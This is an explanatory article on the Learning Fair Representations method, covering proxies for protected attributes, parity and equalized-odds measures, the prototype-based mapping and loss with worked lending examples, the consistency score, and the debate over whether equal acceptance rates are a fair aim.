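# Learning Fair Representations (LFR): how the method works, how to set it, and how classifiers behave on its output

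## The problem LFR was designed to solve

Learning Fair Representations (LFR) is a machine-learning method that rewrites data about people before anyone trains a classifier on it. A classifier is a model that learns from past cases to sort new ones into classes, such as loan applicants to accept or refuse. The rewritten data should hide a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or age group on which the decision should not depend, and keep as much of the other information as possible. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) proposed the method in *Learning Fair Representations*. S denotes the protected attribute, and S = 1 marks the protected group.

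### Why deleting the column is not enough

Deleting the sex column from the training data may not stop a model from treating men and women differently, because other columns can reveal sex. Suppose a bank has records on 100 men and 100 women who borrowed in the past. Sixty of the men and forty of the women repaid. The bank lends to anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above one half, so a model that uses only sex will approve every man and no woman. The bank then deletes the sex column and trains a new model only on the borrower's place in the household, which is listed as "husband" for 80 of the men. If husbands repaid at the same 60% rate as other men, then 52 of the remaining 120 people (20 men and 100 women) repaid, which is 43%. The new model therefore approves the 80 husbands and refuses everyone else, including all 100 women.

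The numbers are invented, but the column comes from Adult, a widely used set of US census records. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) tested Adult for proxies, which are features that stand in for a protected attribute such as sex. The test flagged "Husband" as a proxy for male and "Wife" as a proxy for female. A proxy can be a single feature, like the name on a résumé, or a combination of features, like a browsing history (*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 2025).

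Deleting the protected column sometimes makes a classifier's predictions much less unequal between groups, but not reliably. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained a decision tree on four datasets, with and without the column, and compared how often each group got the favourable prediction. On Adult, the difference between men and women was 16.48 percentage points with the column and 16.65 without it. Deletion reduced the difference between groups slightly on a German credit dataset, from 11.09 to 9.32 points, and on US crime data, from 40.14 to 38.07. On the Dutch census, the difference fell by about half, from 34.91 to 17.92.

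A proxy also doesn't always produce a gap. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) tried to predict the sex of 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card clients from the other columns. Their best models reached an AUC of 0.65, meaning they ranked a random member of one sex above a random member of the other 65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Yet default predictions from models trained on the same data showed almost no difference between the sexes. They take this as proof of hidden discrimination. It seems safer to conclude only that proxies make a gap possible, and that whether one appears depends on how the proxies relate to the outcome.

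Deleting the proxies too would discard useful information, which is the case for rewriting the columns instead. Navya and colleagues removed age, education and marital status but still found traces of sex in the credit limit and the bill amounts, which a lender wants to keep. When Kamiran and Calders removed the columns most correlated with sex, one after another, accuracy fell along with the gap.

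### Measuring fairness and usefulness

Write Y for the true label (1 if the person would repay) and Ŷ for the decision (1 if the bank approves). The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is favourable:

P(Y = 1 | S = s)

In the bank's records it is 0.40 for women and 0.60 for men.

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

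The parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. If a bank approves 56 of 100 men and 44 of 100 women, the gap is 0.12. LFR is designed to reduce this gap, though researchers dispute whether parity is the right criterion when the groups' base rates differ.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds, which compares like with like on the true label:

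P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

When y = 1, this condition requires equal true positive rates, so men and women who would repay have the same chance of a loan. When y = 0, it requires equal false positive rates, so men and women who would default have the same chance as each other. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) adds the absolute differences in the two rates to get a single number between 0 and 2.

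Both criteria compare group averages, and neither constrains how a model treats two particular people. Individual fairness does. It comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, and requires that people who are similar for the task be treated similarly. For a yes-or-no decision the condition comes down to

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

where p(x) is the probability that person x gets a yes and d is a measure, from 0 to 1, of how different two people are for the purpose at hand. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, approval probabilities of 0.70 and 0.62 satisfy the condition, and 0.70 and 0.50 violate it.

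A fair model also has to be of some use. Plain accuracy is a poor guide when one class is much larger than the other, because a model can score well by always naming the larger class. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class:

½ [P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) + P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0)]

A two-class model that ignores its input scores 0.5.

The table shows these measures for three invented models applied to the same 200 borrowers. Models A and B use income and credit history, and the third approves everyone.

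| | Model A | Model B | Approve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women approved, of 40 who would repay | 32 | 34 | 40 |
| Women approved, of 60 who would default | 12 | 16 | 60 |
| Men approved, of 60 who would repay | 48 | 45 | 60 |
| Men approved, of 40 who would default | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Parity gap | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Model A meets equalized odds but fails statistical parity, and Model B does the reverse. The constant classifier in the last column gives everyone the same decision, so both approval rates are 1 (or both 0 if it refuses everyone) and the parity gap is zero. Hardt and colleagues note that a constant prediction also satisfies equalized odds, and Dwork and colleagues note that treating everyone identically always satisfies their individual condition. A parity gap of zero, reported alone, is therefore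 no evidence that any fairness method has worked.

### Where one can intervene

Developers can change the data, the training or the decisions.

Changing the data before training is called pre-processing. Reweighing, one of the techniques that Kamiran and Calders tested, leaves every record unchanged but gives some more influence than others. In their worked example, four of five male job applicants and two of five female applicants succeeded. Half the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants succeeded, so if sex and success were unrelated, successful women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the records. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. The same calculation gives each unsuccessful woman a weight of 0.67, each successful man 0.75 and the unsuccessful man 2. With these weights, both sexes have a success rate of 60%, and an ordinary classifier can train on the weighted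 data.

In-processing changes the training itself. Zemel and colleagues compared LFR with an in-processing method by Kamishima and colleagues. That method trains logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, with a penalty added to the quantity that training minimises. The penalty grows with the statistical dependence between the model's predictions and the protected attribute, and a coefficient sets its weight.

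Post-processing adjusts a trained model's outputs without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues take an existing score, such as a credit score, and choose a separate cut-off for each group so that the error rates match. For equalized odds, the cut-offs may have to be partly random. The decision-maker must also know each applicant's protected attribute when making the decision, a requirement that Kamiran and Calders rule out for their own methods.

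LFR counts as pre-processing because it produces a new dataset. The label is somewhat loose, because LFR learns that dataset using an objective that includes both a parity penalty and a prediction target. Zemel and colleagues say it resembles the penalty methods more closely than the relabelling ones.

### A trusted party and its vendors

LFR produces new data instead of a single fair model because the organisation that prepares the data may not be the one that uses it to make decisions. Dwork and colleagues started from a newspaper report about an advertising network, [x+1], which tracked people's browsing and shopping and sorted them into 66 market segments. Capital One used the segments to decide which credit card to show each visitor. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities towards worse credit offers.

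Their scheme separates a trusted data owner (here the ad network), which holds the personal data, from a vendor (here Capital One), which wants to classify people and doesn't have to be trusted. The vendor may express its preferences as a loss for each pairing of a person with a category. The data owner then looks for the assignment of people to categories that has the lowest expected loss while satisfying individual fairness. The assignment is random. Each person gets a probability for every category, and individual fairness requires similar people to get similar probabilities. The vendor works from the resulting categories.

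The arrangement works because, if the assignment satisfies the individual-fairness condition, so does anything the vendor computes from the assigned category alone. No later step can make two people's outcome probabilities differ more than their category probabilities already do, so nobody needs to inspect the vendor's model.

Zemel and colleagues, who include Dwork and two of her co-authors on the earlier paper, kept this division of labour. In their version, an impartial party, perhaps a regulator, builds the new representation, and several vendors may then train whatever they like on it. They write that such a representation can "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier". A good part of LFR's practical appeal depends on this strong claim.

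Zemel and colleagues also saw two obstacles in the earlier scheme. The first is that it takes the measure of similarity, d, as given. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator might impose a measure or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and they admitted that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available was among the hardest parts of their framework. Someone has to decide how far apart a nurse with a short credit history and a builder with a long one are as credit risks, and do the same for every pair of applicants, without reproducing past prejudice. Zemel and colleagues wrote that, to some extent, this turns the problem of fair classification into the problem of finding a fair distance.

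The second obstacle is that the earlier method doesn't cover new people. It solves one large optimisation problem over a fixed set of individuals, and the solution is a list of probabilities for each of them, so someone who applies later has none. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged this, and a technical remark late in their paper comes close to an answer: a newcomer within a small distance ε of someone in the original set can be given that person's probabilities, which loosens the fairness condition by 2ε. But this still requires d, and it is not a procedure for learning from a sample.

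LFR addresses both obstacles by using the training data to learn a restricted kind of distance and a rule that converts any person's features into the new form. The rule also applies to people who were not in the training data.

### The classifiers and the datasets

A vendor who receives LFR output has to pick a downstream classifier, the model that makes the decisions. Four common types are relevant here.

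A decision tree sends each person through a series of tests on single columns ("income above 30,000?") to an end point, or leaf, and predicts from the labels of the training cases in that leaf. Naive Bayes estimates how common each feature value is within each class and multiplies these estimates together, treating the features as independent within each class. A multilayer perceptron is a small neural network that passes weighted sums of the features through one or more layers of non-linear functions, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. K-nearest neighbours finds the k training cases closest to the new person and predicts the majority or average of their labels.

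Tests of LFR often use two public datasets. Adult comes from 1994 US census data and has 48,842 records, or 45,222 without those that have missing values. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Two thirds of the people are men. According to Kamiran and Calders, the shares of men and women whose true label is "more than $50,000" differ by 19.45 percentage points.

The German credit dataset describes 1,000 bank customers from 1973 to 1975 and labels each a good or bad credit risk. According to Le Quy and colleagues, 35.2% of the women and 27.7% of the men are labeled bad, so the base rates of good credit are 0.648 and 0.723. The gap is larger by age, with 42.1% of customers aged 25 or under labeled bad, compared with 27.2% of the rest. Zemel and colleagues used sex as the protected attribute on Adult and age on German credit. Many other papers use sex on both,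 so two parity gaps published for German credit may compare different groups.

On both datasets, a model can get fairly high accuracy by making the same prediction for everyone. Predicting that nobody earns over $50,000 is right for about 75% of the cleaned Adult records, and predicting that every customer in German credit is a good risk is right for 70%. The balanced accuracy is 0.5 in each case. German credit is also very small. It includes 310 women, so a test set with 30% of the records holds about 93 of them, and changing the decision for one woman moves the parity gap by roughly one percentage point.

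## How LFR rewrites a person's data

LFR describes a person by how close they are to each of K reference points, which Zemel and colleagues call prototypes. A prototype has a value for every feature in the data (for example, an age of 45 and an income of 30,000), but it doesn't have to match any real person. The method learns the prototypes' values during training, then converts each person's features into K membership weights that sum to one. Zemel and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 prototypes.

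*Approaches to Fair Classification*, a university lecture by Pitassi and Zemel (2019), describes a formulation that came before prototypes. One model predicted the label from the representation while an adversary tried to predict the protected attribute from it. Training alternated between the two and was unstable. A finite set of prototypes removes the need for an adversary, because two groups can be compared by averaging each group's membership weights and subtracting.

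An invented example shows the whole calculation. Four past borrowers have one feature each, their savings in thousands. Ana (0.5) and Bea (1.0) belong to the protected group, and Carl (1.0) and Dan (1.5) do not. Ana and Carl defaulted, while Bea and Dan repaid. The two prototypes are at 0 and 2.

### From features to membership weights

The membership weights come from the distances between the person and the prototypes:

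P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ))

Here x is the person's features, vₖ is the location of prototype k, d is a distance and Z is the prototype assigned to the person. Mₙₖ is person n's weight on prototype k. The formula is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one. Because the distances have a minus sign, the nearest prototype gets the largest share.

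Ana's squared distance is 0.25 from the first prototype and 2.25 from the second. Since exp(−0.25) = 0.779 and exp(−2.25) = 0.105, her weight on the second prototype is 0.105 / (0.779 + 0.105) = 0.119. Bea and Carl are halfway between the prototypes and get 0.5. Dan gets 0.881.

*CSC 411 Lecture 23* (Ren and MacKay, 2019) compares the prototypes to the cluster centres in k-means, a standard algorithm for sorting data into groups. K-means assigns each person only to the nearest cluster, whereas LFR divides each person among all the prototypes. K-means also sets each centre to the average of its members, while LFR can place a prototype anywhere that lowers the loss described below.

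With squared distance, the mapping is a softmax of linear functions of the features, the same form as a logistic regression with K classes. This is because −(x − vₖ)² expands to −x² + 2xvₖ − vₖ², and the −x² is the same for every prototype, so it cancels in the division. In the example, the weight on the second prototype is 1 / (1 + exp(4 − 4x)). Pitassi and Zemel's lecture version of LFR starts from a linear softmax and doesn't mention distances.

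### From membership weights to a reconstruction and a score

LFR uses the weights to rebuild the person's features as a weighted average of the prototypes:

x̂ₙ = Σₖ Mₙₖ vₖ

Ana's reconstruction is 0.881 × 0 + 0.119 × 2 = 0.238, about half her real savings of 0.5. An average of prototypes always lies within their range, so every reconstruction here is between 0 and 2.

The prediction is a weighted average too. Each prototype has a score wₖ between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability of a favourable label for someone assigned to that prototype:

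ŷₙ = Σₖ Mₙₖ wₖ

Take w = (0.2, 0.8), so that the low-savings prototype has a 20% chance of repaying and the high-savings one 80%.

| | Savings | Protected group | Repaid | Weight on prototype 1 | Weight on prototype 2 | Reconstruction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | yes | no | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.238 | 0.272 |
| Bea | 1.0 | yes | yes | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Carl | 1.0 | no | no | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
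| Dan | 1.5 | no | yes | 0.119 | 0.881 | 1.762 | 0.728 |

The mean score is 0.386 in the protected group and 0.614 in the other, a gap of about 0.23.

The same formulas apply to someone who wasn't in the training data. A new applicant with savings of 0.8 gets weights of 0.690 and 0.310, a reconstruction of 0.62 and a score of 0.386. The bank only has to store the prototypes and their scores.

### The loss

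Training looks for the prototypes and scores that minimise

L = Az·Lz + Ax·Lx + Ay·Ly

Each L measures one kind of failure, and Az, Ax and Ay set how much each failure counts.

**Lz** measures how differently the two groups use the prototypes. Write M⁺ₖ for the protected group's average weight on prototype k, and M⁻ₖ for the other group's. Then

Lz = Σₖ |M⁺ₖ − M⁻ₖ|

The protected group's average weight on the second prototype is (0.119 + 0.5)/2 = 0.310, and the other group's is (0.5 + 0.881)/2 = 0.690. They differ by 0.381. The averages on the first prototype differ by the same amount in the opposite direction, so Lz is about 0.76. Lz reaches its maximum of 2 when the groups share no prototype.

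This term is the part of LFR that hides the protected attribute. Suppose someone draws one prototype for a borrower at random, using the borrower's membership weights as probabilities, and reveals only which prototype was drawn. Before the draw, the chance that a borrower from the example belongs to the protected group is 0.5. If the second prototype is drawn, the chance falls to 0.310 / (0.310 + 0.690) = 0.31. If Lz were zero, the chance would stay at 0.5 whichever prototype was drawn. Pitassi and Zemel describe this as zero mutual information between Z and S, meaning that knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. A classifier that receives all K weights instead of a single draw may still learn more about the protected attribute.

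Zemel and colleagues add that when Lz is merely small, P(S = 1 | Z = k) must be close to P(S = 1) for every prototype. That isn't quite right. The difference between the two is

P(S = 1) · P(S = 0) · (M⁺ₖ − M⁻ₖ) / P(Z = k)

and it can be large if few people are assigned to prototype k. Suppose half the population is protected, and a prototype has an average weight of 0.002 in the protected group and 0.0001 in the other. It adds only 0.0019 to Lz, yet 95% of the people assigned to it are protected. Their broader conclusion survives, because so few people land on such a prototype that the total leak is small. It would be little comfort to those few.

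**Lx** measures how much of the original data the reconstruction loses:

Lx = Σₙ (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²

With several features, LFR adds up the squared errors across them. In the example, Bea and Carl have no error, and Ana and Dan are each off by 0.262, so Lx = 2 × 0.262² = 0.137. Lx is the only term that penalizes losing information that doesn't help predict the label, and a vendor with a different prediction task might need that information. Pitassi and Zemel's lecture version leaves this term out.

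**Ly** measures how badly the scores predict the true labels:

Ly = Σₙ [−yₙ log ŷₙ − (1 − yₙ) log(1 − ŷₙ)]

This is the usual loss for logistic regression. It is near zero for a confident correct score and very large for a confident wrong one. Ana defaulted and has a score of 0.272, so her loss is −log(1 − 0.272) = 0.317. Dan's loss is the same. Bea and Carl each have a score of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693, which brings the total to 2.02.

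Lx and Ly are sums over people, while Lz compares averages, so doubling the number of people roughly doubles Lx and Ly and leaves Lz unchanged. If all 45,222 people in the cleaned Adult data had a score of 0.5, Ly would be about 31,000, while Lz would be at most 2. Ren and MacKay instead divide Lx and Ly by the number of people and Lz by the number of prototypes. A published value of Az is hard to interpret without knowing which form of the loss the code uses.

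### Fitting the model

Zemel and colleagues minimise the loss with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. At each step it adjusts all the parameters at once, using the slope of the loss and how that slope changed over the last few steps. With 10 prototypes and 20 features, there are 200 prototype coordinates and 10 scores to learn.

In FairDiverse, an open-source Python toolkit, LFR training starts every prototype coordinate and score at a random value between 0 and 1. It then runs a version of L-BFGS that keeps the scores in that range but leaves the coordinates unbounded. Different random starts can lead to different prototypes.

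L-BFGS works best on smooth functions, but the absolute value in Lz has a kink at zero, where the two groups' average weights are equal. This may be one reason for a fit to stop slightly short of equality.

Two widely used Python libraries, AIF360 and Fairlearn, give the quantities in the 2013 paper different names:

| Quantity | Symbol | AIF360 | Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prototypes | K | n_prototypes | n_prototypes |
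| Prototype locations | v | prototypes_ | prototypes_ |
| Prototype scores | w | coef_ | coef_ |
| Weight on reconstruction | Ax | reconstruct_weight | reconstruct_weight |
| Weight on predicting the label | Ay | target_weight | target_weight |
| Weight on hiding the protected attribute | Az | fairness_weight | fairness_weight |
| Feature weights (explained below) | α | not listed | alpha_ |

### What happens when a prototype moves

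The three terms pull the prototypes in different directions. The next table keeps the scores at 0.2 and 0.8 and changes only the locations.

| Prototypes at | Lz | Lx | Ly | Gap in mean scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 2.02 | 0.23 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 2.48 | 0.11 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.50 | 1.71 | 2.65 | 0.15 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.77 | 0 |

Moving the second prototype from 2 to 1 halves Lz. Ana is now equally close to both prototypes, so her weight on the second rises from 0.119 to 0.5, while Dan's stays at 0.881. But Lx increases because no reconstructed value can now exceed 1, and Dan's savings of 1.5 become 0.88. Ly also increases because the two borrowers who defaulted now have higher scores. Ana's rises from 0.27 to 0.5, and Carl's from 0.5 to 0.64.

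Moving the prototype away, to 3, also reduces Lz. Everyone except Dan now has almost all their weight on the first prototype, so the groups look more alike. But the reconstruction is bad, and Bea's savings of 1.0 are reconstructed as 0.14.

With both prototypes at 1, all four people have the same weights and the same score of 0.5. Nobody can recover the protected attribute, or anything else that distinguishes the four people, from these weights, and the classifier is constant.

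The weights Ax, Ay and Az determine which of these arrangements has the lowest total loss. When Ax is 0.01, Ay is 1 and Az is 0.5, prototypes at 0 and 2 give a total loss of 2.40, the lowest of the four, and two prototypes at 1 give 2.78. If Az is 5 instead, the total for 0 and 2 rises to 5.83, while the useless arrangement with both prototypes at 1 stays at 2.78 because its Lz is zero. A large Az can therefore make a constant classifier the best solution, so the weights need to be chosen carefully.

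### Equal average weights give equal average scores

Lz compares membership weights and doesn't involve the scores or any decision. Zemel and colleagues acknowledge that this is an indirect way to make decisions fair. They chose it because the impartial party controls the representation but not what a vendor does with it.

For LFR's own predictions, the link to fairness takes two lines to prove. Suppose that M⁺ₖ = M⁻ₖ for every k. Then

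mean score of the protected group = Σₖ M⁺ₖ wₖ

= Σₖ M⁻ₖ wₖ = mean score of the other group

The first line holds because each person's score is a weighted sum of the w's, so the average score is the same sum with each weight replaced by its average. The second line follows from substituting the equal averages.

A similar argument covers the realistic case in which the average weights are only nearly equal. The gap in mean scores is |Σₖ wₖ (M⁺ₖ − M⁻ₖ)|. Each group's average weights sum to one, so the differences M⁺ₖ − M⁻ₖ sum to zero, and subtracting ½ from every wₖ leaves the gap unchanged. Since wₖ lies between 0 and 1, wₖ − ½ is never larger than ½ in size. Therefore

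gap in mean scores ≤ ½ Lz

In the example, the gap is 0.23 and the limit is 0.38. If the scores were 0 and 1 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, the predictions would improve, with Ly falling from 2.02 to 1.64, and the gap would reach the limit. Lz would not change.

The bound holds for any scores between 0 and 1, including scores that a vendor fits later to predict something else. The impartial party can therefore publish one number that limits the gap in mean scores for every predictor that is a weighted average of the membership weights. The bound doesn't cover yes-or-no decisions made with a cut-off, or a decision tree trained on the weights.

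### Feature weights, and why they may differ by group

So far every feature has counted equally in the distance. The full model gives each feature i its own weight αᵢ:

d(xₙ, vₖ, α) = Σᵢ αᵢ (xₙᵢ − vₖᵢ)²

A feature with a large α strongly affects which prototypes a person resembles, and a feature with an α of zero has no effect. L-BFGS fits the α values together with the prototypes and scores.

Feature weights can correct for units, among other things. If the bank records savings in hundreds instead of thousands, the borrowers are at 5, 10, 10 and 15 and the prototypes at 0 and 20. Every squared distance becomes 100 times larger, so Ana's weight on the second prototype drops from 0.119 to practically zero, although her savings are the same. A feature weight α of 0.01 restores the original prototype weights.

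Zemel and colleagues then learn separate feature weights for the protected group (α⁺) and for everyone else (α⁻). This is meant to handle what they call the "inversion" problem, where the same quality signals different things in two communities. Dwork and colleagues had described a case in which the most talented students in one culture go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while in another culture the reverse is true. An employer that knows only the second culture and looks for people with a background in economics will pick the wrong members of the first, even if it hires equally from both. Zemel and colleagues use the example of university admission, where high economics grades may predict success for applicants from one community and sporting excellence may predict it for applicants from another.

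For example, students in two communities might be marked from 0 to 2 in economics and in sports. One prototype is at (0, 0) with a score of 0.2, and another is at (2, 2) with a score of 0.8. If both features count equally, a student with 2 in economics and 0 in sports is equally far from both prototypes and scores 0.5. If only economics counts in the first community and only sports counts in the second, a student with the same marks scores 0.79 in the first community and 0.21 in the second.

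This flexibility means that the system needs each applicant's group to select the right α's when it makes a decision. Some organisations don't collect that information. Current software tends to avoid the problem. Fairlearn learns a single set of feature weights and requires the protected attribute only during training, while FairDiverse has no feature weights.

Zemel and colleagues ranked the features in Adult, where the protected attribute is sex, by the difference between the weights α⁺ and α⁻ that their model had learned. The top feature was "never married", which had a larger weight for women than for men. They take this as a sign that the model can adapt to an inverted situation. The result shows that the two groups' distances came out differently, but it is weaker evidence that being unmarried means something different for men's and women's incomes. The fitting procedure chooses the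 α's to lower the whole loss, so they could differ simply because that brings the two groups' average membership weights closer together.

### Similar people and similar treatment

Zemel and colleagues rely on the mapping for individual fairness, and no term in the loss directly rewards it. The mapping applies the same smooth formula to everyone in a group, so people with nearly the same features get nearly the same membership weights and scores.

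If d obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), moving from person x to person x′ changes each exp(−d(x, vₖ)) by a factor of at most exp(d(x, x′)). The sum in the denominator changes by at most the same factor, so no membership weight can change by more than a factor of exp(2d(x, x′)). Dwork and colleagues had used the same formula, with the individuals themselves in place of prototypes, because it guarantees a bound of this kind.

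However, LFR's squared distance doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so this guarantee doesn't apply. How sharply the weights change depends on where the prototypes are. With prototypes at 0 and 2, a difference of 0.1 in savings changes a score by at most 0.06. With prototypes at 0 and 10, the weights still change smoothly, but they change so steeply near the midpoint that the formula acts almost like a cut-off. Two people with savings of 4.95 and 5.05 have weights of 0.27 and 0.73 on the second prototype, and their scores differ by 0.28.

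Dwork and colleagues wanted the public to be able to discuss and refine the distance that determines which people count as similar. LFR instead learns its distance during optimisation. If the optimiser sets a feature's α near zero, the model treats people who differ only in that feature as alike, without anyone having judged whether that is reasonable.

Feature weights that differ by group limit the argument further. The two students with identical marks got scores of 0.79 and 0.21, so in this version similar people are guaranteed similar treatment only within their own group. Dwork and colleagues considered a similar compromise for affirmative action, keeping the similarity condition within each group and relaxing it between groups, partly because comparisons across groups may be less reliable. If economics marks mean different things in the two communities, students with equal marks aren't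 similar in the relevant sense, and treating them differently may be the fairer choice.

### Measuring individual fairness with the consistency score

To test individual fairness, Zemel and colleagues introduced a consistency score, yNN, which compares each person's prediction with the predictions for their k nearest neighbours. The formula in the 2013 paper has a misprint: it subtracts the sum of the neighbours' predictions instead of their average. If a model approves everyone and k is 5, each person contributes |1 − 5| = 4. Dividing by k and subtracting the result from 1 gives a consistency of 0.2. The correct score is 1, because everyone gets the same prediction as their neighbours.

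*Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023), a survey, and *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) both use the average:

yNN = 1 − (1/N) Σₙ |ŷₙ − (1/k) Σⱼ ŷⱼ|

where j runs over the k nearest neighbours of person n. In the savings example with k = 1, Bea and Carl are each other's nearest neighbour and have equal scores. Ana and Dan each differ from their nearest neighbour by 0.228. The consistency is 1 − (0.228 + 0.228)/4 = 0.89.

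*iFair* (2018), which presents a method for learning individually fair representations, also corrects what it calls "a minor bug" in the formula, but in another way. It takes the difference from each neighbour separately and then averages the differences:

yNN = 1 − (1/(Nk)) Σₙ Σⱼ |ŷₙ − ŷⱼ|

The two corrections agree when every prediction is 0 or 1, but they can disagree when predictions are probabilities. For example, a person might have a score of 0.5 and two neighbours with scores of 0 and 1. Under the first formula, this person is perfectly consistent because their score equals the neighbours' average. Under the second, they are 0.5 away from each neighbour.

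That case also shows why a high score doesn't establish individual fairness, which is a condition on every pair of people. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) proves that, for a closely related measure, treating nearby pairs fairly limits how far a person's prediction can differ from the local pattern, though the two conditions aren't equivalent. *On the use of graph models* reports a criticism by Waller and colleagues that averaging can hide unfair treatment of individuals, but still uses the score because it is simple.

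Zemel and colleagues found that LFR had higher consistency than the three methods they compared it with, on all three datasets. They think this is probably because the loss rewards keeping information about the original features. LFR's scores may also vary less from person to person. A constant classifier has a consistency of 1, and the comparison used the version of each model with the smallest parity gap, which favours nearly constant predictions. The consistency figures therefore need to be read alongside accuracy.

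The score also depends on how one finds the neighbours. The 2013 formula does not specify how to measure distance, and the 2023 survey describes the measure as Manhattan distance, the sum of absolute differences across features. *iFair* looks for neighbours in the original data with the protected attributes removed. If someone looked for them in LFR's output instead, people whom LFR had moved close together would count as neighbours, and the score would be too favourable to LFR.

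## Deciding whether equal acceptance rates are the right aim

LFR pushes a classifier towards statistical parity, meaning equal rates of favourable decisions, regardless of why the groups' rates differed. In the invented bank's records, 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women repaid. Whether the bank should now approve equal shares of men and women depends on what caused that difference and on how a loan affects the person who gets it. The user can't determine either from the dataset alone, and has to resolve both before fitting anything.

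### Two assumptions about the records

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish between the qualities a decision-maker wants to judge and the data it has. A college may want to judge applicants' grit, for example, but see only their scores on a survey about grit. Nobody can observe these qualities directly, so any claim that a decision is fair rests on an assumption about how the data relate to them.

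One possible assumption, called "what you see is what you get", is that the records reflect people's real differences with little distortion. Under this assumption, fairness means treating people with similar records similarly. Forcing equal acceptance rates would then be unfair, because it would give different outcomes to people who are alike.

The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same spread of the relevant qualities, so any large gap in the records comes from measurement. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African-American test-takers. They prove that if the groups really are equal, a process that gives them equal outcomes can't discriminate, in the sense of driving the groups further apart than they are in their real qualities.

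They also allow a second reading of "we're all equal". On this reading, the groups may differ today, but for reasons outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school, so the decision-maker should treat them as if they did not differ. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but the arguments differ, because evidence could refute the claim that two groups are equally creditworthy but not the claim that a bank ought to treat them that way.

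The truth may also lie between the two assumptions. Suppose 55 of the men and 45 of the women are really creditworthy, and biased recording has widened the gap to 60 and 40. A bank that follows the records then approves too few women, but one that approves 50 of each group approves too few men. As Friedler and colleagues point out, equal outcomes discriminate against the better-performing group whenever the groups really differ.

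Friedler and colleagues describe LFR as an attempt to bridge the two views because it aims for both parity and similar treatment of similar people. These aims are fully compatible only if the records are accurate and the groups are equal, in which case the records would show almost no gap for LFR to correct. If the records distort one group more than the other, treating people with similar records similarly carries the distortion into the decisions. In practice, someone who chooses LFR is relying on "we're all equal" for comparisons between groups. Similar treatment still makes sense within each group if the distortion affects its members about equally.

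### The case for equal rates

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) discusses a lending example from Reuben Binns in which women have worse repayment records than men. Lenders may have been more lenient with men and let them pay late. Equally reliable women would then have worse credit histories, which is measurement bias. Another possible cause is that women are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder. The histories would then be accurate, but social circumstances would have reduced women's ability to repay. Hertweck and colleagues call this "life's bias".

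The moral argument for parity applies equally to both causes. A woman controls neither her lender's leniency towards men nor the social structures that leave more women raising children alone, and it seems unfair to disadvantage people for things they aren't responsible for. If men and women start life with the same potential, either cause would justify equal approval rates. The argument is strong because it holds even when every record is correct. Better data would not address it, because a more accurate model would only predict the effects of single parenthood better.

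Parity also has a technical advantage when the records are wrong. Equalized odds compares people with the same recorded label, so mistakes in the labels affect it, whereas the parity gap doesn't use the labels. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, recommends parity where flawed or biased measurement has made the label untrustworthy, or where a regulation or standard calls for it. The best-known example of such a standard is the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines of 1978. As Hertweck and colleagues explain, an employer may be liable for discrimination if one group's hiring rate is less than four fifths of another's. Hiring rates of 44% and 56% would narrowly fail, with a ratio of 0.79.

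But not every difference in circumstances is unjust. Hertweck and colleagues mention the view that parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the habit improves the children's later test scores and is more common in some cultures than others. On that view, the resulting gap in scores gives no reason to enforce parity. Someone who defends parity on grounds of life's bias therefore has to say which inequalities are unjust, and people disagree about that.

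### The case against

The most obvious objection to equal acceptance rates is that groups may differ in ways that matter to the decision. Zemel and colleagues raised it at the end of the 2013 paper. They wrote that every formulation of fairness so far had aimed to eliminate all bias, although in many circumstances the outcome is directly correlated with group membership. In their example, people from one population are much more likely than others to succeed at university. One remedy they mention is a quota, which sets a rate of positive decisions for each group, and the rates may differ. They say LFR can readily handle quotas, but they don't give the modified loss function. They would have preferred another kind of control, and they left open the problem of finding a framework that forces neither equality nor quotas.

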